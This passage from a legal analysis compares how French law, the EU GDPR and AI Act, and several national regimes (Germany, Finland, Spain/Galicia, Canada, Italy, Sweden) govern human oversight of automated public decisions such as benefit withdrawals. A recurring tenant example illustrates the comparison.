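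The second reading is more convincing for the safeguards as a whole, because the court would probably not have gone through them at such length if Parliament could have left them all out. But a requirement of "appropriate safeguards" does not specify which ones. Parliament could replace one with another, and the court did not indicate the minimum number required.

Some of the conditions also have constitutional support of their own:

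| Condition | Support apart from the 2018 list of safeguards |
|---|---|
| Review by a court | Strong. Article 16 of the Declaration includes the right to an effective judicial remedy. |
| Rules defined in advance, no unapproved self-learning | Fairly strong. The court's answer under Article 21 assumes that the authority sets the rules beforehand. |
| Disclosure of the algorithm | Moderate. Article 15 of the Declaration has protected access to administrative documents since 2020, but Parliament may limit it. |
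| No sensitive data | None in these two decisions. |
| Administrative appeal not decided by algorithm alone | None in these two decisions. |

The condition that guarantees a human decision is thus among those with the least constitutional support. Parliament could argue that review by a human judge is enough. It could not easily use the 2020 decision to justify keeping an automated system secret, since the court accepted secrecy in that case partly because people were making the decisions.

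EU law partly makes up for this, because after SCHUFA a law that authorises automated decisions under Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR should provide for human intervention. But the Conseil constitutionnel would not reliably enforce this requirement. When it reviews a statute adapting French law to an EU regulation, it strikes down only manifest conflicts with the regulation and leaves the full check to the ordinary and administrative courts (paragraph 3). General French case law on repealing safeguards might also help, but only where the Constitution protects the underlying right.

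### When an official signs

Most of the 2018 conditions apply only to fully automated decisions. If an official takes part, these conditions do not stop an authority from processing health data, keeping the algorithm's workings secret on the permitted grounds or using a self-learning system. Authorities therefore have good reason to describe their decisions as partly automated.

Like the EU's regulators, the Défenseur des droits does not accept that description when an official merely clicks "validate". Citing the lawyer Winston Maxwell, the ombudsman adds that officials must know the algorithm's limits and consider whether each case is unusual.

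One case concerned Affelnet, the system that helps assign pupils to upper secondary schools. Formally, an education official makes the assignment with the help of a commission. In 2021 the system rejected all of one girl's choices in the first round. Her parents were surprised, given her marks, and asked for the information behind the decision, which showed a score of 0.000 for her school results. The education authority corrected the mistake but could not show the ombudsman that the commission had worked on her file. The authority suggested that a zero might mean an exemption or an absence, which the ombudsman thought was all the more reason to check. The ombudsman concluded that the decision had been fully automated and suspected that many others were too. This is only one complaint, and the error came to light because the parents asked for the information.

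Parcoursup raises the same doubt on a larger scale. In 2018 the university Paris I received 14,777 applications for its law degree, and committees have about a month to examine them. A committee that read every file together, over twenty days of eight hours, would have 39 seconds per file. If twenty members divided the files among themselves, they would have 13 minutes per file, which is feasible, though probably not on top of a teaching job. According to a senator, the algorithm's first ranking at another Paris university eliminated a large share of the files. The Défenseur des droits considers that there was no human intervention for those applicants.

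The ombudsman recommends binding criteria for what counts as human intervention, set before an authority starts using a system. As a fallback, it suggests a test proposed by the legal scholar Liane Huttner, under which the rules for fully automated decisions apply if the algorithm's result is clear, precise and complete enough to serve as the decision. The recommendation to withdraw the tenant's benefit would meet this test whether or not the official read the file, so nobody would have to prove what the official did.

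The difficulty is the ban on sensitive data, because many social benefits depend on health or disability. If a system calculates the exact amount of a disability benefit, its result may well be complete enough to count as the decision. The procedure would then be unlawful because the system uses health data, even with an official in charge. The ombudsman asks for clearer guidance on what counts as sensitive data and for a debate on whether the ban is still appropriate.

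### What happens when people ask or sue

People who invoke the French disclosure duties rarely obtain the information they request. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 exercise in which researchers at a university near Paris requested information about 14 algorithms, some of them private. They received six substantive replies, five of which were refusals. In the sixth, the public employment service sent the source code of a program that prioritises jobseekers' emails.

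The team then collected every ruling it could find from June 2022 to August 2024 in which a party had relied on the duty to disclose algorithms. Of the 163 rulings, 161 concerned social benefits, mostly demands to repay money. Claimants suspected that they had been checked because of a risk score and complained that the letter did not mention the score. That argument succeeded once, in December 2022, when the administrative court of Cergy-Pontoise annulled a demand to repay housing benefit because the decision did not mention the algorithm.

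Claimants did much better overall, winning about 40% of cases for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. According to the study's table of cases, courts annulled 66 decisions on these other grounds, in whole or in part, and rejected 94 claims. Of the remaining two cases, one ended in a partial annulment and the other needed no ruling.

The courts usually reasoned that the algorithm had only selected the person for a check, and that an official had then examined the evidence and made the decision. In 37 rulings they added that the duty to mention an algorithm merely helps people request information, so omitting the mention does not make a decision unlawful. In five rulings they faulted claimants for not proving that the authority had used an algorithm. Ducros and colleagues object that only the authority has that proof, and that French administrative courts do not normally expect a party to produce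 evidence that only the other side holds.

The courts also disagree about which decisions the duty covers. Eight rulings suggest that it applies only if the algorithm was the sole basis for the decision. Five others, including one from France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, extend it to decisions based wholly or partly on an algorithm. The broader view fits the text better, since the code does not contain the word "sole".

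Part of the confusion dates from 2018, when the Senate's law committee wanted the statute to void any decision that was based on an algorithm but did not mention it. The government accepted the sanction but put it in the data protection statute's article on fully automated decisions. A missing mention therefore voids the withdrawal of the tenant's benefit if software alone made the decision. If an official signs the recommendation, the tenant has to persuade a judge that the omission matters, which only one claimant in the study managed.

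The sample is narrow because the public database of rulings is incomplete and one lawyer, who had trained in internet law before specialising in social benefits, represented the claimants in 90% of the cases. Officials had formally made almost all of the contested decisions, so the figures are little guide to how courts would treat a fully automated one, but they do show how seldom anyone raises the issue. According to the CAF network's description of its controls, the family benefit offices alone carry out 27.5 million automated checks, compared with 1.6 million in which staff ask for documents. The automated checks compare what claimants declare with other bodies' records, much as the tenant's agency does.

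Ducros and colleagues doubt that SCHUFA will help people who contest a repayment demand, because the EU court treated the score as a decision separate from the later refusal of credit. They suggest challenging the selection itself. Fifteen organisations had already gone to the Conseil d'État in October 2024 to contest the risk score used by the CNAF, the national fund that runs family benefits. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net reports in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that ten more joined them in January 2026 and that an internal CNAF study from 2025 acknowledged the algorithm's discriminatory effects.

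The CNAF published the source code of its current algorithm on 15 January 2026. Five days later, it was still arguing in court that the code had to stay secret, according to the claimants' reply. The claimants expected a public hearing in the spring of 2026 and wanted the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. If the score were ruled to be a fully automated decision in itself, the CNAF would have to meet all the 2018 conditions, including the duty to tell each person scored about it.

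## What human oversight does the EU AI Act require?

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to supervise, override and stop a high-risk AI system while it is in use. It does not generally require anyone to examine an individual case before the system decides it. Most of these duties will apply only from December 2027, and public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

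The Act divides the duties between providers, which develop AI systems and market them or put them into service, and deployers, which use them. If the housing agency buys its software, the supplier is the provider and the agency is the deployer. If the agency develops its own, it is both. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) describes the high-risk rules as product safety obligations, very different from those in the GDPR. This description makes much of the Act easier to understand, because the Act regulates AI systems more than the decisions made with them.

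### When software counts as AI

The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12 of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) excludes systems that automatically carry out operations under rules defined solely by people. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also note that not every automated decision-making system falls under the Act.

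The program that decides the tenant's benefit only calculates an average and compares it with a limit, so it is probably not an AI system under the Act. If so, it can end the benefit overnight without any of the Act's oversight duties applying. Fully automated decisions usually come from programs like this, so the Act largely leaves them out and mainly covers software that advises officials.

Some software built on hand-written rules counts as AI, because Recital 12 includes systems that draw conclusions from knowledge people have encoded. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added a list of AI types that includes "expert and knowledge-based systems". The list is only used to classify the bodies that certify AI systems and does not change the definition, but it confirms that a system can be AI without machine learning. A benefits program that determines automatically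 which of several thousand rules to combine might qualify. The boundary is unclear, and an agency that wants to avoid the Act has a reason to call its program ordinary software.

### Which public uses are high-risk

Most AI systems that matter here are high-risk because their provider intends them for a use listed in Annex III. The list includes:

- deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them
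- in policing, assessing the risk that someone will offend or become a victim, judging the reliability of evidence, and profiling people during investigations
- in migration, assessing the risk posed by people who want to enter or stay, and helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications
- in the courts, helping judges to research facts and law and apply the law to a case
- in education, deciding on admissions and assigning people to schools or universities.

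The European Commission counts housing benefit as an essential benefit but not tax remission, which it does not consider a benefit or service as such. Ordinary tax assessments do not appear in Annex III, although they are among the decisions that states automate most. A recital of the Digital Omnibus also gives tools for assessing permit and licence applications as an example of AI systems outside the high-risk category, while acknowledging that biased tools of this kind can shut some groups out of public services.

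The classification depends on what a system is for, so adding an official does not take it off the high-risk list. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, stops applying once a person is meaningfully involved. The Commission's draft, for example, treats software that flags benefit applications for a fraud check as high-risk, even though a caseworker takes over from there, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. It is doubtful that Article 22 applies to such tools.

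Being on the list does not make a use lawful either. The GDPR continues to apply alongside the Act, and under recital 63 the Act does not in general provide a legal ground for processing personal data. The agency still needs an authorising law under Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR if it wants an AI system to withdraw benefits by itself.

### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system from the high-risk rules, even if its use is on the list, when it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider has to show that the system does one of four things:

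- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions.

The provider makes this judgement itself, but must document it and register the system in an EU database. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their economic situation or reliability. A model that predicts whether this tenant is receiving benefit wrongly is therefore always high-risk.

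In the Commission's examples, a chatbot that tells a caseworker an applicant's age is exempt, while one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk. Software that summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits is also exempt, provided the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports. This last example is the least convincing, because if the summary omits a diagnosis and the caseworker reads nothing else, the software has in effect decided the case. The exemption then depends on how carefully officials work, which the provider claiming the exemption cannot control.

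Combined systems are even harder to classify. Suppose the housing agency uses AI to read figures from scanned payslips and passes them to the fixed-rule program, which withdraws benefits automatically. It seems better to treat the AI step as high-risk, since a single misread digit could make the program withdraw the tenant's benefit. The Commission's draft also suggests this reading, because it denies the exemption to functions that feed into outputs with a material influence on an individual case. The argument against it is that the Act lists turning scans into data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and the program that makes the decision is probably not AI, so no part of the procedure would be high-risk.

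Article 6 also contains a small non-regression rule. The Commission may change the four conditions by itself, but under Article 6(8) its changes must not "decrease the overall level of protection" that the Act provides. The rule binds only the Commission, so Parliament and the Council can still amend the exemption, or delete Article 6(8), through the ordinary legislative procedure. The word "overall" also leaves room to argue that a gain in one area makes up for a loss in another.

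### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For benefits software, the provider might build a screen showing which wage records led to each result. It might also instruct the agency using the software to check every file in which monthly income suddenly doubled, which would catch the tenant's late wages.

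The system must enable the people overseeing it to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

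Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider has to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, perhaps through training material or on-screen warnings, but Article 14 does not make a decision invalid if an official gives in to that bias. Experiments and case files are needed to find out whether officials resist it.

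### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14(5) is stricter about remote biometric identification, which identifies people by checking features such as their face or gait against a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. A border gate that only compares a traveller's face with their passport photo does not count, but it would if it also searched a police database.

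A deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act therefore requires a person to examine the result before anyone acts on it, which it does not require for benefits. But EU or national lawmakers can drop the requirement if they consider two checks disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where authorities have some of the strongest reasons to use the technology.

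A narrower safeguard still applies to the police, who under Article 26(10) may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a system that identifies people in recordings. Article 5 contains a similar rule for live identification. These provisions come closest to reserving decisions for people. The two-person check goes less far because it covers only identity. Two officers might confirm that the person in a video is the tenant without having to judge what should happen next.

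### What the agency must do

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This resembles meaningful human involvement, except that it does not mention time. "Support" could include enough time for each file, but the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the oversight measures. An agency could therefore argue that the number of overseers is for it to decide.

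Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. The logs might help a court find out whether officials ever departed from a recommendation. But the litigation over Austria's jobseeker scores lasted five years, so an agency that deletes its logs after six months may have little evidence left when a court needs it.

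The agency must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to assist in making them.

Article 27 generally requires a public body to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. The assessment describes how and how often the body will use the system, whom this will affect, the specific risks, the human oversight, and what the body will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The body then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. Since July 2026, it may reuse relevant parts of the data protection assessment that the GDPR requires.

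The assessment forces an agency to think about oversight in advance and produces a document that others can criticise, but the agency can go ahead without the authority's approval. Article 27 sets no minimum amount of oversight, so an agency could accurately report that one employee will supervise 10,000 decisions a night.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even when an official made the decision, as long as the deployer based it on the system's output.

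The Article 86 right to an explanation applies only where EU law does not already provide one, and EU or national law can restrict it. A contribution from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, welcomes the right but argues that it may remain secondary to its GDPR equivalent. This seems correct for fully automated decisions, where the GDPR already requires an explanation. Article 86 adds more when a system only supports an official's decision. If an official signed a tenant's withdrawal decision, the tenant could ask what the system had recommended without first proving that the official merely followed it. However, Article 86 would give the tenant only an explanation, not a right to have a person review the case.

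### May a supervised system still decide alone?

Suppose an AI system withdraws 10,000 benefits overnight. Its overseer understands the system's weaknesses and can reverse any withdrawal or stop the whole run. The next morning, the overseer checks 100 files. The other 9,900 withdrawals take effect without anyone examining them, so they are fully automated decisions even though someone was supervising the system.

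The Act's wording allows for AI systems that make decisions themselves. Its definition of AI includes systems that produce decisions, Article 26(11) refers to high-risk systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions", and Recital 53 refers to decision-making "whether human or automated". The European Commission's *Essential Services* includes the example of a system that checks an application against external databases and then "generates a decision" on eligibility for social benefits. The Commission classes this system as high-risk without suggesting that a caseworker has to approve each result.

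Article 14 can also be read more strictly, as requiring someone to look at each withdrawal before it takes effect. It requires oversight to be effective and to aim at protecting fundamental rights, and the overseer must be able to override the system "in any particular situation". If losing a month's rent could cost the tenant their home, reversing the decision afterwards may be too late.

This argument works for some systems, since oversight has to match the risk, but it is much weaker as support for a general rule that people must decide. In the next paragraph of Article 14, the legislature required human confirmation before any action based on biometric identification. It would hardly have needed that paragraph if the Article already required a person to approve every result. Being able to intervene in any case also does not oblige a person to examine every case.

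Recital 61, on courts, offers better support for a human decision. It accepts that AI may assist judges but says that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The EU's Court of Justice relied on a recital in SCHUFA and might do so again, but Recital 61 concerns the administration of justice, and the Act has no matching sentence for benefits offices. It would therefore be hard to argue that Recital 61 gives the tenant a right to a human decision.

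### How the coverage compares with Article 22

The two laws overlap less than their subject matter suggests. An agency can fall under both, either or neither.

| Question | Article 22 of the GDPR | High-risk rules of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rules? | A seriously significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement | An AI system intended for a use in Annex III, unless exempt |
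| Do they cover fixed-rule software? | Yes | Mostly no |
| Do they cover a score that an official uses? | Only if the official draws strongly on it | Yes, for listed uses |
| Do they cover software that picks benefit claimants for fraud checks? | Doubtful | Yes, if it is AI |
| Do they cover automated income tax assessments? | Yes | Generally no |
| Must a person decide? | Yes, unless an exception applies | No, apart from the limits on biometric identification |
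| Can the person affected demand human intervention? | Yes, where an exception allows automation, though for authorising laws this rests on SCHUFA | No |
| Is there a right to an explanation? | Yes, through Article 15, if the decision is automated | Yes, even if an official decides |

Under these rules, Article 22 covers the tenant's original program, but the AI Act probably does not. The AI Act would cover a learning system that only recommends withdrawals to a careful official, while Article 22 would not. If officials sign whatever that system recommends, both laws apply.

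### When the rules start to apply

The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 6 (including the classification under Annex III) and Articles 14, 26 and 27 by sixteen months, so they apply from 2 December 2027. The definition of AI and most of the Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025.

Systems already on the market get more time. Under Article 111(2), high-risk systems introduced before the December 2027 date are subject only to the Act's prohibitions unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must in any case comply by 2 August 2030. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. The housing agency could install a product in 2029 that another agency first used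 in 2027, and wait until August 2030 to comply. Components of certain large EU databases, including those used for visas and border control, have until the end of 2030 if they were in service before August 2027.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the postponement covers only the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Probably no one can use that right yet, because it depends on a system being high-risk and the article that classifies systems does not apply until December 2027. An agency could also argue that the Act does not yet bind it under Article 111(2), because its current system predates December 2027. The tenant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, but the agency seems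 to have the better argument.

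## Which public decisions do other countries reserve for people?

Germany and Finland mainly reserve for people the decisions that call for individual judgment, and Canada's federal government reserves those with serious effects. Italy lets AI support officials but not replace them, while Sweden's general law allows authorities to automate any decision. A guarantee against regression would need a test like individual judgment or serious effects, since few people would want an official to read every speeding report.

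### Discretion in Germany

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a decision to be fully automated only if the automation has a legal basis and the decision involves no discretion. The section took effect on 1 January 2017 as part of a law modernising tax procedure, according to the legal scholars Ludwigs and Velling. Both conditions are still in Lexmea's online copy of the Act, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*. One provision that allows automation, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets regional broadcasters automatically issue notices about the household broadcasting fee, again only where they have no discretion.

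Section 35a would not help a German tenant, because housing benefit falls under the Social Code, which has its own rule. Section 31a of the Code's tenth book allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. It does not mention discretion. A monthly income that suddenly doubles may well be such a reason, but the Code doesn't define what counts as one.

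German law also requires authorities to consider relevant facts that a person reports and that the automated procedure would miss. A bill in the state parliament of Baden-Württemberg proposed the same duty for that state's authorities. If the tenant writes that January's record includes December's wages, the agency cannot rely on a program that doesn't take the letter into account. But the tenant may not know there is anything to report. Ludwigs and Velling point to exceptions from the duty to hear people when authorities use automatic equipment. The Social Code also lets an agency skip the hearing when it adjusts an income-related benefit to changed circumstances.

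### Individual consideration in Finland

In Finland, the test is whether a case needs individual consideration. Under rules in force since 1 May 2023, an official must decide any matter that needs further investigation or a case-by-case assessment, according to the transport and communications agency Traficom. *Automated decision-making*, by the pension insurer Varma, adds that software may also decide a case once a person has assessed the points that need individual consideration.

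The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* describes the procedure at one Finnish authority. The authority decides separately for each type of matter whether to use automation, and each decision states the grounds and the laws that apply. Cases that don't meet the conditions for automation go to a person, and anyone who receives an automated refusal can ask for an administrative review.

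Section 35a treats all tenants under the same legal rule alike, but the Finnish test can distinguish between them. An agency could send a file to an official whenever monthly income has doubled, and leave the rest to the program. That would catch the late wages. But the authority decides in advance which circumstances need a person, so a careless list would miss the late wages. And if the statute had a hardship clause, an official could assess only the hardship and leave everything else to the program, so nobody would look at the tenant's income.

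Hirvonen (2023), a Finnish legal researcher, described the bill behind these rules as covering only fully automated, rule-based decisions. The limit to rule-based automation excludes learning systems, and Traficom confirms that it does not use them for automated decisions. The limit to full automation leaves decision support largely unregulated. For example, software at PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, also drafts decisions for officials, and this doesn't count as automated decision-making under the Act.

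### The Spanish argument for reserving discretion

In Spain, the idea that the law should keep some decisions for people is called *reserva de humanidad*. Its best-known advocate is Juli Ponce Solé, a professor of administrative law in Barcelona, who brought the term into the Spanish debate on AI in 2019. In *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial* (2024), he compares the idea to the rule that only career civil servants may exercise certain public powers, because their protected status helps them stay impartial.

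The argument starts from the right to good administration, which appears in Article 41 of the EU Charter and which Spain's Supreme Court considers implicit in the Spanish Constitution. This right obliges an authority to weigh all the relevant factors with due care. On this view, an authority with discretion must look for the best solution in each case, rather than pick any lawful one.

Ponce Solé argues that fixed rules breach that duty because whoever writes them decides the outcome before seeing the case. English lawyers call this fettering discretion. An authority may adopt a policy, but it must not "shut its ears" to someone who asks for an exception. In 2015, Spain's Supreme Court similarly annulled part of a decree on medicine prices. The statute had given the authority discretion to revise certain prices, but the decree had reduced the revision to a calculation with a single parameter.

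Learning systems are more flexible, but Ponce Solé argues that they lack empathy and cannot reason by abduction. An official needs empathy to recognise relevant factors such as poverty, disability or an honest mistake. Abduction means inferring the most plausible explanation for a surprising fact. For example, an official who sees income of €2,800 in January and €1,400 in each of the next two months would probably guess that one wage arrived late, and check. Ponce Solé adds that an authority cannot give proper legal reasons for a discretionary decision made by a system whose workings nobody can follow.

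The duty to hear people also applies where the authority has no discretion. EU and Spanish law generally require an authority to hear people before deciding against them, and Ponce Solé infers that a human must consider what they say. If the law requires a hearing before the benefit ends, the agency cannot fully automate the withdrawal, even if the calculation is simple. The hearing would also let the tenant explain January's figure in time.

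Ponce Solé does not object to AI that helps an official decide. Parliament could even authorise automated discretionary decisions by express statute, provided it can show that they respect the right to good administration.

### Objections to the argument

Other Spanish scholars see no reason to exclude discretionary decisions from automation. Ponce Solé quotes Gamero, who argues that discretion exists so that an authority can adapt to circumstances, and that designing an algorithm can be a way of adapting. Huergo Lora thinks that learning systems make sense where the law leaves the authority some discretion.

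The reply is that a design fixed in advance cannot respond to the particulars of a case. This argument works well against fixed rules but is less convincing against a learning system that uses hundreds of facts about each applicant. For those systems, Ponce Solé has to rely more on the arguments about empathy and abduction.

Ponce Solé distinguishes empathy from sympathy, so an official's empathy need not lead to favouritism. An official can understand what an eviction would mean for the tenant without taking the tenant's side, and considering several points of view should make the decision more impartial. That seems right about good officials, but not all officials are good, and Ponce Solé accepts that people differ in empathy and can train it. The argument therefore supports careful recruitment at least as much as it supports excluding machines.

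A harder objection is that machines improve. Ponce Solé bases the argument on the technology of 2023, which he did not expect to change much in the short or medium term. He mentions Man and Damasio's proposal to give machines a sense of their own vulnerability, from which empathy might one day develop, but treats it as a hypothesis. Ponce Solé (2025), in *El derecho a una buena administración, la automatización, los sistemas algorítmicos*, still holds that AI can neither empathise nor reason by abduction. The claim about abduction is now hard to defend. A current language model that reads the tenant's payslips and wage records can suggest that a late payment explains them, even if it does not reason the way a person would.

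### Galicia's version

A bill presented to Estonia's parliament in 2022 would have let authorities automate discretionary decisions if an internal guideline specified precisely enough how to use that discretion. The legal scholar Pilving, whom Ponce Solé cites, objected that an algorithm's answer could only be provisional, because the authority must depart from it when fairness requires.

Galicia, a Spanish region, adopted a similar rule in April 2025. Article 12 of its AI law, which has *reserva de humanidad* in its title, lets AI issue administrative acts by itself only if they require no subjective assessment or legal interpretation (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025). Article 12(4) makes an exception if the authority has issued instructions that define the ordinary cases "in a detailed and unequivocal way". The system must also be unable to change without supervision, and people must be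 able to understand and challenge its results.

Article 12(5) also requires a person to make the final decision if the effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, or if acting on the system's output could endanger someone's life or their physical or psychosocial integrity.

If the tenant's agency used AI, the phrase "for the quarter" would require legal interpretation, which would prevent automation. The agency could then issue an instruction that wages count in the month they arrive. This would be bad for the tenant, but an authority would at least have decided the legal question openly instead of leaving it to a programmer.

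Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *O despregamento da intelixencia artificial nas comunidades autónomas*, argues that Article 12 provides for human validation rather than a true reservation, because it closes no area of administration to AI. An authority may use AI even for discretionary decisions with irreversible effects, if a person validates the result and makes the final decision. Tahirí Moreno expects few authorities to meet the demanding conditions of Article 12(4), but thinks an authority can avoid the ban by having the head of the competent body approve the system's output.

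The criticism also applies to Ponce Solé's proposal, which allows AI in a supporting role. A more basic problem with Galicia's Article 12 is that it covers only systems that meet the EU AI Act's definition of AI, so it would probably not protect the tenant from the averaging program.

### Seriousness in Canada

In Canada's federal government, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment, including fixed-rule programs. It applies even when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

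Before using a system, a department has to assess its impact. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* covers, among other things, people's rights, health and economic interests, and how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. The resulting score places the system on one of four levels. In the directive's April 2023 version, these levels determine who may decide:

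| Impact level | Typical effects | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | Software alone |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | Software alone |
| III | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A human makes the final decision |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | A human makes the final decision |

The government revised the directive in 2025 and kept the four levels.

A system that withdraws housing benefit might be rated level II, since the department can repay the money later. If tenants who miss a payment often lose their homes, level III would fit better, and an official would have to decide. But the department assesses the system as a whole before introducing it, so if it chooses level II, software can also decide the case of a tenant who already faces eviction.

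In November 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record when people override a system and use these records to find problems. Such records would help show whether officials ever depart from the system's result, which is the question the Austrian courts faced over the AMS scores. However, the directive is a government policy, not a statute, so the Treasury Board can change it without asking parliament.

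### AI as support only in Italy

Article 14 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 allows public authorities to use AI only to support their decisions. A person keeps the power to decide and bears sole responsibility for the result. The rule applies regardless of how much discretion a decision involves or how serious it is.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, had earlier been more open to automation. Its decision 881 of 2020, which Ponce Solé quotes, dealt with an algorithm that had assigned teachers to posts around the country. The court found algorithms particularly useful for standardised procedures with many applications, verifiable data and no discretion. It based this on the constitutional principle of good administration, from which Ponce Solé draws quite different conclusions.

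In decision 8472 of 2019, the court had also seen no reason in principle to limit algorithms to bound decisions, but it required a person in the process who could check, confirm or refute the automated result.

The 2025 law takes its definition of AI from the EU's AI Act, so an Italian agency could probably let the averaging program withdraw the tenant's benefit under the Council of State's looser conditions. Oddly, if the agency replaced the program with a learning system that recognised late wages, the new system could only make a recommendation.

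### General permission in Sweden

Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, lets a single official, several officials together or an automated procedure make a decision. It sets no conditions about discretion or the effects on the person.

The Act's other safeguards still apply to automated decisions. Before deciding, an authority must normally tell the person what material it relies on and give them a chance to comment. Seeing the €2,800 figure in advance could help the tenant more than having an official sign the decision, provided the person or system that receives the comment can act on it.

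Sweden's Section 28 may not satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR by itself. Since SCHUFA, the CJEU has required laws that authorise fully automated decisions to provide for human intervention, and Section 28 does not. Sweden could argue that its general rules on correcting and appealing decisions make up for this omission.

### The tenant's case under each test

The next table shows whether the agency could let software alone withdraw the benefit. The first version of the case has only the €1,500 limit. The second adds a clause that lets the agency keep paying in cases of hardship. The third drops that clause, but tenants who lose the benefit will probably lose their homes. The table leaves out the GDPR, which also applies in the EU countries.

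| Test | Plain limit | Hardship clause | Likely loss of home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Yes, if a legal provision allows it | No | Yes, if a legal provision allows it |
| Finland | Yes, unless something needs individual consideration | Only after a person has assessed the hardship | Same as for the plain limit |
| Canada | Yes, at level II | Yes, at level II | No, at level III |
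| Italy, if the software is AI | No | No | No |
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Galicia, if the software is AI | Only with an instruction on late wages | Only with instructions on late wages and hardship | No |
| Ponce Solé's proposal | Not if the law requires a hearing | Only if a statute expressly allows it | Not if the law requires a hearing |

The mistake about the late wages occurs even under the plain limit, where most of these tests allow automation. A program can get the facts wrong even when the law leaves no choice, so discretion is a poor guide to where software goes wrong. The Finnish test could catch the mistake if the agency chose its conditions well. A hearing before the decision could also catch it.

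### What happens as software improves

Section 35a would reserve discretionary decisions for officials even if software became better at them, because the test is whether the law grants discretion. But part of the section's practical effect came from technical limits. It does not require a person to interpret phrases such as "prevailing public interest", and officials have done so only because conventional programs could not. Now that language models can produce plausible answers, the main obstacle to automating these decisions is the requirement that a legal provision allow it.

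Legislatures and agencies can also reduce officials' discretion. If parliament replaces the hardship clause with a points table, software may apply the table under section 35a, and officials lose the power to make exceptions. An agency in Galicia could do much the same by issuing an instruction. Better software makes both changes more tempting, because an agency gains more from turning a judgment into a rule once it can automate the rest of the procedure.

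Finland's restriction of automation to rule-based systems stays in force as learning systems improve, but it becomes harder to keep. If a learning system handled files more accurately than rules written by people, the legislature would come under pressure to drop the restriction. The text of Italy's rule would also stay the same, but officials would have fewer reasons to depart from a recommendation and might stop looking for them.

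The arguments from empathy and abduction are the most likely to weaken as technology improves, since Ponce Solé presents these as things machines cannot do yet. The duty to hear people is more durable if it means that someone responsible for the decision must listen. However, Article 41 of the Charter guarantees the right to be heard but does not specify that a human must listen.

Canada's test holds up best against technical progress because it depends on how serious a decision's effects are, and losing a home is just as serious when the software is good. The scoring is its weak point, because departments answer the questionnaire about their own systems and the tool gives credit for safeguards. A well-protected system can therefore receive a lower impact level and no longer require a human decision.

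## Do the people in the procedure really decide?

Officials who work with software rarely reject its recommendations. This doesn't prove that they have stopped deciding, because a careful official would also rarely reject accurate recommendations. People in experiments don't follow recommendations blindly, but they don't reliably correct wrong ones either. To find out whether an official really decides, and so whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies, an agency has to measure how many of the software's mistakes the official catches.

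### Deferring too much, or selectively

An official with automation bias accepts a machine's output too readily. Such an official would approve withdrawing the tenant's benefit even with the payslips open, because the program has already worked out €1,867.

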